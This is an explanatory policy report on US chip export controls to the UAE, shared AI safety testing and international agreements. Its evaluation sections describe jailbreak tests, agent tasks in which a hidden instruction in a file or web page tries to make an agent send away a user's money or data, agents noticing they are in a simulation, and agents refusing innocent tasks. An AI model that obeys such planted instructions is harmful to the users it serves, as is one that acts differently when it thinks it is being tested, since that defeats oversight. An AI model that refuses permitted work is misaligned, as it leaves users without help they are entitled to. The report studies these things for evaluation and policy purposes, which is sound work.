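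Core42 maintains that these duties survived the July rule. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Combs reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and pointed to the assurance agreement and the company's physical and access controls. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, supports part of this account. It doesn't name G42, but it notes that some Emirati companies developed special systems for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion to satisfy earlier licences.

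In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to build a further "assurance framework". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's undersecretary for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. American officials would share a live view of G42's clusters, which Helberg said would give them "total transparency". He also described the arrangement as voluntary.

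Cryptographic tracking can provide quite strong evidence of where a chip is. A chip with a secret key can sign a reply to a trusted server, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The round-trip delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, while a reply from Beijing would take about 60 milliseconds. But this doesn't show where the chip's user is. Someone could be logged in from Shanghai, so G42 also has to check its customers.

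It is less clear who checks G42. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and has promised to monitor the chips it licensed in 2025. Counting chips is fairly ordinary work for such an officer, but auditing login records and corporate ownership takes different skills. Export licensing records are also normally confidential, so the public case for G42's controls comes mostly from G42, Core42 and American officials who support the partnership. A published audit by an outside firm would be much better evidence.

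### Diversion, remote access and theft

Diversion means passing controlled chips, or remote access to them, to a buyer the exporter did not approve. Licences, the approved list and G42's tracking system all address diversion of the chips themselves. A large buyer that wants to keep receiving chips also has a strong reason to prevent this.

For years the controls were weaker on remote access, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets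 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

At 60,000 TPP per chip, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300 chips

At 40 per cent utilisation, 200 of these chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a little over half the estimated training compute of K2 Horizon. So the limit still allows a Chinese company to rent enough chips to train a small model, but not a large one. The company could rent 200 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but if it trained a single model across them, the sites would probably count as linked.

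The rule also covers intermediaries. A licence is needed if a customer uses the machines to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence. Chip suppliers must ask data centres about their customers. Katten warns that if a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

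Chip controls do less to prevent theft of model weights. Licence conditions can make theft harder by requiring locks, guards and limits on who logs in. When a buyer no longer needs a licence, those protections depend on the assurance agreement, the contract with the model's developer and the buyer's own interest. The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights would have given Washington more say over which models companies could send to the Gulf, but it would not have stopped theft either.

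None of these measures helps decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose MBZUAI trained a model on properly guarded chips in Abu Dhabi, with no Chinese customers and no missing hardware. Even if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, MBZUAI could publish its weights without breaking any of the chip rules described here.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers certain chip sales to China, requires an outside laboratory to confirm by testing that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. A licence can therefore depend on independent test results, but BIS has so far applied the idea to hardware.

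### Did Washington give up its leverage?

Contributors to Just Security argued in July that the United States had given up control over compute, potentially one of its most valuable geopolitical assets, for no visible new security commitments. The export licences had limited Chinese remote access, so those limits would disappear for buyers who no longer needed a licence. Washington would also have less information and less legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf.

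Several law firms read the same rule more narrowly. Morgan Lewis writes that it "does not generally ease" exports of advanced computing items to the UAE. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), Squire Patton Boggs disputes press reports that controlled goods no longer needed a licence, saying the rule widens access to licence exceptions but leaves the licensing system in place. Greenberg Traurig (2026) also contrasts the headlines with the practical benefits for some Emirati companies.

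Squire Patton Boggs is right that the change affects very few companies in the UAE, but it can still affect most of the chips. The firm advises exporters who may deal with any Emirati company, while for AI, two companies matter far more than the rest, and both are on the list. The firm's point also fits military goods and satellites better than chips. For chips going to approved buyers, the text provides that "a license is not required".

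Just Security's criticism about remote access was stronger in July than it is now. BIS placed the November limit among the end-use rules, which the exemption for G42 doesn't override, so G42 needs permission before it gives a Chinese company large amounts of computing power, even on chips it bought without a licence. The limit probably closes most of the remote-access gap, if BIS enforces it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which raises some doubt about how keen BIS itself was.

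Just Security's other complaints still hold. Al Kaissi may well be right that Core42's duties continue, since an assurance agreement doesn't lapse just because BIS changes a list. But if G42 broke a promise that was no longer part of a licence, the US government might have to rely on the agreement's own penalties or threaten future sales. Licence applications also gave officials regular chances to ask questions, and BIS expects the rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year across all goods, not only chips.

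Washington kept an important source of leverage because the exemption for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To keep it, the companies must "become U.S. companies" or get new approval. Nobody outside the administration seems to know what becoming a US company means. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares or placing sensitive operations under a separate American board, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, but G42 did not commit to this in its public statement to EnterpriseAM.

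EnterpriseAM suggests three possible reasons for the deadline. The administration may want a checkpoint in case technology reaches China, leverage in talks about Emirati investment, or a stake in G42. None of these reasons concerns the safety of Emirati models. According to Just Security, Commerce reportedly approved the 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges. If officials use chip access to secure investment again in April, they will have less bargaining power left for anything else.

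American ownership of G42 would help somewhat with oversight, because American courts and investigators could get its records more easily. But that access could ruin one of G42's main products, the "sovereign AI" it sells to governments that want their data beyond the reach of foreign law. An American warrant can cover data that an American company holds abroad. The change would matter less for model safety, because American companies don't need federal approval to release a model either.

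### What China shows about chip controls

Chinese developers have faced American chip controls since October 2022 and have still come close to the frontier. By most recent estimates, the best open models, nearly all of them Chinese, trail the leading closed models by about four to seven months. The controls, at least in this form, have not kept determined developers years behind.

Chip export controls seem to make developers' work harder. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300 chips, and presents this as an effect of the November rules. It also cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC, which manufacture chips for other companies, halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences.

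But China is a poor test of export controls, because the controls changed repeatedly and had large gaps. Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and the US also approved direct sales to them. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department approved sales of about 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies.

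If all the approved chips were Nvidia H200s, they could together do about ten times as many 16-bit operations per second as the 35,000 GB300s that G42 received permission to buy. It is unclear how many reached China. Chinese developers' lag of several months therefore reflects a mixture of controls, exceptions to them, Chinese engineering and the advantages of American companies. Nobody can observe how close they would be without controls.

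Slower development gives defenders more time to prepare, even if testing doesn't improve. But the controls don't seem to have made Chinese companies more careful, judging by the weak safeguards on Z.ai's and Moonshot's open models.

A complete cut-off would hurt a Gulf developer more than it hurt China, which has far more engineers and a large chip industry of its own. A partial limit would do surprisingly little. With the assumptions used above, one GB300 can do about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The number of chips needed for a model is its training compute divided by that figure:

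K2 Horizon: 2.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 7.8 × 10²¹ ≈ 360 chips

Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 7.8 × 10²¹ ≈ 1,540 chips

Even if failed runs and experiments raised the number of chips needed fivefold, a model on Moonshot's scale would take less than a quarter of the chips authorised for G42 in 2025. To prevent such a project by limiting quantities, Washington would have to leave G42 with too few chips to run the data-centre business that the two governments agreed to build. Setting a condition on how G42 uses the chips would make more sense.

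### Chips in exchange for safety tests

Suppose the Commerce Department renewed G42's status in April 2027 on one new condition. Anyone who used G42's chips to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would have to give the model to outside testers before release. That threshold is low enough to cover a successor to K2 Horizon, but the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ might be too high.

G42 could identify most of these projects from its own records. A run of that size takes about 130 GB300s for 90 days, and a customer can't easily hide that reservation from the company that owns the machines. The November rule already gives G42 a reason to record who its large customers are. G42 would have to add the testing requirement to its contracts, so that MBZUAI accepted it when renting the chips.

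CAISI, the American testing body, would be a natural choice to judge the models. It is part of the same department as BIS, which would be the wrong body for this because its officers know about shipments, ownership and military goods. CAISI could report the results, and BIS could decide whether G42 had kept to the agreement. The Emirati government might object to an American body testing its national model. A joint team could be easier to accept, but the testers would need to be able to publish results without Emirati permission.

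The condition would also have to specify what happens if a model does badly on the tests. If MBZUAI could publish a dangerous model as long as it had tested it, the tests would reveal the danger without preventing the harm. If Washington could veto any release, it would control Abu Dhabi's technology policy, which Emirati leaders would probably reject. One possible compromise is for MBZUAI to keep the weights private for a fixed period while it fixes the problem, or to offer the model only through its own servers.

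Enforcement would be the weakest part of the arrangement. BIS can stop the next shipment, but it can't easily take back chips that are already in Abu Dhabi. If G42 ignored the condition after receiving 35,000 chips, it could keep training for years. Open weights can't be recalled after release, so the tests must come first, and they should take place while G42 is still waiting for chips it wants. Approving the chips in yearly instalments would give Washington more leverage than approving them all at once.

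The United States also might not carry out its threat. The UAE is a wartime ally with large stakes in American AI companies, and it has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake have invested in G42. An American president who valued the alliance and these investments would be reluctant to stop chip sales just because MBZUAI had released a model a month early. A threat of a smaller penalty, such as delaying one shipment, would be more credible.

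The testing condition also raises a problem of fairness. OpenAI can buy chips for the UAE without a licence too, but it would not have to meet the condition. Emirati officials could reasonably ask why MBZUAI should face a stricter rule when its models are much weaker. The Commerce Department could address this by applying the condition to every company on the list, including the eight American ones. That would cover far more dangerous models, though those companies would lobby hard against it.

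MBZUAI could also avoid the condition by training elsewhere, for example on computers rented by its laboratories in Silicon Valley or Paris, because a rule attached to G42's chips wouldn't cover that work. To cover it, MBZUAI would have to make a promise about its models wherever it trained them.

Moving its whole AI programme to Chinese chips would set the Gulf back badly, which weakens the usual objection that a demanding export condition would push it towards them. China's own companies still sought hundreds of thousands of American chips in 2026, and Moonshot wanted to rent Nvidia machines abroad, which suggests that Chinese chips were too scarce or not good enough even in China. G42's American partners would probably leave if it went back to Chinese equipment, and BIS has warned since 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips can break American export rules.

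A single training run, however, doesn't require American chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about a third of the speed of a GB300. About 1,100 910Cs could repeat K2 Horizon's main training run in 90 days, and 4,800 could repeat Kimi K3.1 Pro's, assuming the same utilisation, which is optimistic for less familiar software. Abu Dhabi could probably obtain that many. American chip controls therefore give G42 a strong reason to cooperate, but they can't guarantee that every important Emirati model gets tested.

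The outcome therefore depends on how burdensome the condition is. A two-week delay like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 would hurt MBZUAI far less than losing access to American chips. MBZUAI plans to publish its weights anyway, so showing them to testers early would reveal few secrets. Abu Dhabi would have much more reason to look for Chinese chips if Washington demanded a permanent veto or used the tests to protect American companies from a competitor.

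## How could shared evaluation cover these developers?

If chip sales were conditional on testing, Washington and Abu Dhabi would both have to accept the testers. Any government could download a public model such as K2 Horizon and test it without Abu Dhabi's agreement, much as British and American institutes have tested Chinese open models. But such a test comes too late to stop the release. Testing before release requires either an invitation from the developer or an Emirati institute that other countries trust, and the UAE doesn't appear to have created such an institute.

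In a shared evaluation, several countries or institutes test AI models with common methods or pool their results. The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the testing bodies of ten governments. Neither China nor any Gulf state belongs to it.

### How a shared test works

Suppose Britain, Singapore and the UAE wanted to know whether an AI agent built on K2 Horizon would help a fraudster who writes in Gulf Arabic. They would first have to agree on the risk. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells testers to write down why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure, and check that the test measures it. "Helps with fraud" would be too vague a definition. For example,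 the three countries would have to decide whether an agent fails if it begins a fraudulent transfer and then stops to ask a question.

Governments that distrust one another may not agree on which harms to include. The UAE would probably accept a test for fraud but be less willing to accept one that measures how readily a model helps police identify dissidents. A shared test therefore tends to cover only the risks that every participant is willing to include.

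Next, the partners write the tasks and translate them. A literal translation can ruin a task. In a 2025 exercise, Canada's testers found that a Cantonese question about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem was out of copyright in Canada. Agents are harder to test because the team must also translate parts of the simulated software, which can fail if a name is changed in the task but not in the software. A partner may also withhold its best questions for fear that a rival will train a model on them to inflate its score.

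The testers then need access to the model. They can download an open model, but the developer of a closed one has to grant access, and the developer's government may object. Testers who can only send questions and read answers may be unable to turn off the model's refusals, and could wrongly conclude that a model can't do harm because it refuses harmful requests.

When the partners run the model, they have to agree on settings such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The network's guide says that testers should score every model's answers in the same way but may need different prompts to find out what each model can do. Finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability is called capability elicitation. A biased tester could cheat quite easily by spending much more time on elicitation for its own country's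 model than for a rival's. The guide says that testers should record each change they make and its effect, which would at least expose such a difference to anyone who could read the records.

An AI model often scores the answers while people check a sample. The partners must therefore agree on which model to use, and an Emirati developer might not accept an American one. They also have to decide what to publish, preferably before they know the results, because a country whose model does badly will have a strong reason to call for secrecy.

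### Who belongs to the network

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same members when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

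SK Telecom and Mistral therefore have an institute from their home country in the network, but MBZUAI, Humain, Moonshot and DeepSeek do not. Membership is a weak indicator of how advanced a country's developers are, since Kenya is a member and China is not.

Chinese experts want something similar. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for countries to coordinate their safety tests so that others can compare and review the results. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, with contributors including Alibaba Cloud and the Arab ICT Organization. An Emirati institute could plausibly work with both this group and the network.

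The network has little power of its own. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes it as a loose arrangement for sharing information, not designed for political action. The network's first guide covers only the easier kind of test, in which software grades a model's answers to existing questions. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps a person do a task better than an internet search would. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would want all of those. The members plan to work on tests of agents next.

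### What the joint tests found

The network's members have published three joint exercises.

| Published | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | several | mathematics, reading, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | ten | safeguards against five kinds of harm; a separate hacking exercise |
| July 2025 | one closed and one open model in the main fraud and leakage tests, both unnamed | nine in those tests | agents: fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |

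The first exercise was a rehearsal in which technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They recorded their settings and ran Meta's open model on two testing platforms to see how settings and platforms affected the results. None of the three tests measured anything dangerous.

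Singapore led the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricks to get around a model's safeguards). They translated some or all of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran both models in every language, and native speakers at the participating institutes graded the answers.

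On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, except on privacy, where English did worse. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. The report names both models but doesn't identify which one did better. This avoids embarrassing a developer, but it means the results can't help anyone choose between the two models.

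The automated judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain the work on hacking. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as email or a bank account (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data.

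The closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller open one passed 23 per cent. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing an innocent request or using a tool wrongly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. A low pass rate can therefore make an incompetent agent look more dangerous than it is.

The sample was also small. If the true pass rate is 46 per cent, the usual margin of error with 156 tasks is

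1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points either way. Many of the differences between languages could be chance, especially as the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues say that they were mainly testing the method, and as a trial of method the exercise was useful. It showed, for example, that the two automated judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and usually erred towards leniency.

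Neither of the 2025 exercises included Arabic in its main language tests, although both included Farsi. An Emirati institute could fill that gap by supplying Arabic-speaking graders.

But supplying a language gives a member limited influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and Kenya has no documented role in running models in any exercise. Canada has none either, so money alone can't explain the difference. The records don't show whether the two countries wanted a larger role.

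The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by November 2026. The network has continued to meet and publish advice, but sixteen months is a long time without one when new flagship models appear every few weeks.

### Three ways to test a non-member's model

| Route | When testers get the model | Who can block the test | What testers can examine |
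|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a public model without consent | usually after release | nobody, once the weights are out | the published model |
| Testing by invitation | before release, if the developer agrees | the developer or its government | whatever the developer shares |
| A national institute in the network | before release, if the law or a contract requires it | the national government | possibly closed government systems too |

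Testing models without the developer's consent has produced the most useful results so far. CAISI, the American institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to much newer models.

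CAISI and its British counterpart then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It never gained full control in their Chrome tests, but the scoring also counted partial progress towards a working attack. On that measure, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the American models averaged 28.5.

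CAISI published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the testers must have had some other access, perhaps through Moonshot's online service. Governments can sometimes test an open model this way shortly before its weights are released, but a company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the test questions. Four days would also have been very little time to persuade Moonshot to change its plans.

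For a Gulf model, the main obstacle to this route is probably that institutes have little interest in testing it. Skilled testers are scarce, so a British or American institute has good reason to test Moonshot's models before those of a Gulf developer that is far behind Moonshot.

MBZUAI could solve the timing problem by inviting testers to examine a model's weights a month before publication. It could also provide staff to answer questions and a version of the model without refusal training. Singapore would be a good first choice of tester because it has led two of the network's exercises, and neither Washington nor Beijing would regard it as an agent of the other.

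But invitations are easy to withdraw. Britain's institute had tested American models before release for years. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models until American authorities judged them secure. Britain announced in October that it had regained early access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but the minister responsible said he was "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" that depended on another country's technology. If one of America's closest allies can lose its access, an arrangement between MBZUAI and a foreign institute needs a written contract. A chip licence that required the test would make withdrawal even harder.

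### An Emirati institute

The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, a public policy school in Dubai, proposed the third route in July 2025. Its paper *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* called for a UAE Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to research the security of advanced AI, develop ways to verify commitments and coordinate with other countries. The school argued that the UAE had become a centre of AI infrastructure without becoming a leader in AI security, and that an institute would help the country meet its security promises to the United States.

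The brief claims three advantages for the UAE: its skill in cybersecurity, its position as a trusted partner of competing powers, and the scale of its state investment through MGX and G42. The cybersecurity skill is a real advantage. The UAE's position between competing powers helps only if they trust it, and both have reasons to be careful about what they share with it. State investment would fund the institute but is also the main reason to doubt the institute's independence, because the state would be testing its own investments.

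Faisal Al Bannai, who oversees TII, made a similar case at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026. Khaleej Times reported that he wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and safety standards that change with the technology. He wanted testers to examine a system that makes decisions in a hospital more closely than one that writes emails. The network is trying to develop common benchmarks, so the UAE could support his proposal by applying to join.

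There is no public sign that the UAE has set up an institute of this kind. It was not a member of the network in July 2026, and three months later Al Bannai was still describing independent testing as something countries ought to build. The only concrete project he announced was AgentGuard, a set of filters that TII is developing to stop AI agents from taking forbidden actions. He admitted that it wouldn't catch everything. AgentGuard may well be useful, but it can't serve as an independent check on TII, because TII is building it and Al Bannai oversees TII.

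Adan and colleagues propose that an independent tester must be free from undue influence by both the developer and whoever supplies the tester's computers. It must also be able to run and repeat its own tests, and keep operating for years. The UAE could easily provide the machines and the money, which is more than most African evaluation projects in their analysis have. Freedom from influence would be harder to ensure. If the institute rented its computers from G42, it would have to test some of its own supplier's work.

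The Emirati institute would be more independent with its own machines, a budget fixed for several years, a legal right to publish and a director from outside the council that oversees AI in Abu Dhabi. But foreigners would still have to take much of this on trust. A more convincing safeguard is for another institute to repeat the tests. MBZUAI publishes its models' weights, so Singapore could run the Emirati institute's test of K2 Horizon on its own computers. Comparing the scores would probably reveal whether the Emirati institute had been too lenient. That check wouldn't work for closed systems inside ministries, where the institute's independence would matter most.

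### Bias and leaks

A government has reasons to make a rival's models look bad. CAISI reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding roughly steady. The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST made promoting American AI one of the aims of its industry consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

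The Kimi K3 test also gave critics grounds to question it. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) points out that the American models in the comparison were unnamed. The testers had also switched off those models' outer safeguards. Switching them off is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates how much help a criminal would get from the versions on public sale.

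Open weights limit how far a tester can mislead people, because others can test the same model. When they have done so, the American figure has looked a little high but not absurd. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at eight months, compared with five months in the British hacking tests and four to six in Epoch AI's general estimate for open models. Some of the difference may come from the different measures. For a Gulf model, two institutes from countries with different interests should run the test, and the developer should see the method beforehand and be able to object in the published report.

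Being more open about the tests raises the risk that sensitive material will leak. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers publish their purpose and method but withhold dangerous questions and the details of successful attacks.

Testers can run an open model on their own computers, so neither the developer nor its government sees the questions. Britain, for example, could test K2 Horizon's knowledge of pathogens without showing Abu Dhabi the questions.

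Keeping test questions secret makes bias harder to detect, and no procedure fully removes this tradeoff. As a workable compromise, countries could each keep their own test secret and compare only the rankings. If British and Chinese institutes wrote their tests separately and both ranked K2 Horizon below GLM-5.2 in hacking ability, outsiders could have some confidence in the result without reading either test. If the rankings differed, the institutes could compare their methods before deciding whether to share any questions.

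### What a passed test proves

A good result can do harm if people take it as a guarantee. The agents in the third joint exercise sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, and a model that notices may behave differently in real use. Testers can also miss an ability if they elicit it poorly, and anyone can retrain an open model after it has passed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are. Its report also calls for an American alternative to those models, so it is not neutral, but the warning applies to models from any country.

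Arithmetic sets a limit too. Suppose an agent got through all 156 tasks without one harmful action. The highest true rate of harmful actions that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about

3 ÷ 156 ≈ 1.9 per cent

An Emirati ministry that used the agent for 10,000 similar tasks a month could therefore see as many as 190 harmful actions despite the perfect score. To lower that limit to one harmful action per thousand tasks, the testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test, in the same language and with the same tools.

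Testing is still useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, while finding nothing is weaker evidence whose value depends on how hard the testers tried. Testers should therefore publish the version they tested, the languages, the number of attempts and how much effort they put into eliciting the ability, and they should test again when the model or its tools change. A ministry should also start with a small trial in which people approve each important action, because real use will produce situations that no tester thought of.

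## Would an international agreement have to include the newcomers?

An international agreement could oblige developers to keep a model private if tests reveal that it is dangerous, which testing alone does not. If the agreement aimed to limit the most capable models, it would need China from the start, because Chinese developers are close enough to American ones to benefit if the Americans held back. It could begin without the Gulf states, but they would have to join, or accept the same limits through their chip supplier, before a Gulf developer could train a model as dangerous as those the agreement restricted. That deadline would come sooner if the leading developers paused for a long time.

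### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study why competitors might neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

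c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' caution makes no difference to the outcome. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins with a safe AI;
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a safe AI;
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one when µ is small.

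Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

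s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, extra teams increase the danger, because each team becomes less likely to win and so worries less about the quality of the AI it would win with.

Armstrong and his co-authors plot races between two and five teams, with enmity at 1 and at 0.5. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
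|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams can sometimes lower the risk. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

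### Does a distant follower make the race worse?

The formulas above treat all teams as equals before the race, which is a poor description of Anthropic and MBZUAI. Public tests show that K2 Horizon is far behind, so the most realistic case is the one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety then depends only on its lead over the second team:

s = lead ÷ e

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, a close rival 0.7 and a newcomer 0.3, with e = 1. The newcomer would lose even if it took no precautions, so it has no reason to skip them. If teams that sign a binding agreement behave like a single team, the risk depends on who signs:

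| Who signs | Strongest outsider | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | close rival (0.7) | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader and newcomer | close rival (0.7) | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader and close rival | newcomer (0.3) | 0.6 | 40% |
| All three | none | 1 | 0% |

The capability figures are invented, but the order in which signatures matter follows from the model. The newcomer's signature does not reduce the risk until the close rival has signed. After that, how much the signature matters depends on how far behind the newcomer is. If the newcomer's capability were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a risk of 20 per cent would remain without its signature.

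Artificial Analysis's index puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, with Moonshot further back and K2 Horizon far behind. By this reasoning, the American companies need an agreement with one another first, then one with China, and only later one with Abu Dhabi.

A pause that left out the newcomer would let it narrow the gap. Suppose the leader and the close rival stop improving their models while the newcomer gains 0.1 every six months. After 18 months, their lead over it would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. If they then resumed the race, the risk would be 70 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

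Chinese developers trail American ones by about four to seven months, so American companies that paused alone for much longer than that could lose their lead. The chips authorised for G42 in 2025 would take about five and a half months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, not counting experiments and failed attempts. An agreement to pause for two years would therefore probably have to include the Gulf, though a three-month pause could safely leave it out.

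The model fits misuse badly because, in it, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A developer that loses can still publish weights that give criminals a new ability. To prevent that, an agreement has to cover every developer whose next open model could be better than the others at something dangerous, even if it ranks low overall.

The results on information also weaken the case for inspections, since the risk in the table is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But public rankings already show roughly who is ahead, so inspectors would add little to the danger if they kept the scores of unreleased models confidential.

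### Bound through the supplier

A Gulf developer might not have to sign an international agreement to be bound by its limits. If the United States accepted limits on its own developers, it could require foreign buyers of its chips to accept the same limits, just as it could make testing a condition of selling chips to G42.

Washington can impose such conditions quickly. On 16 November 2026 it announced that advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The requirement took effect three days later and did not need the five countries' agreement.

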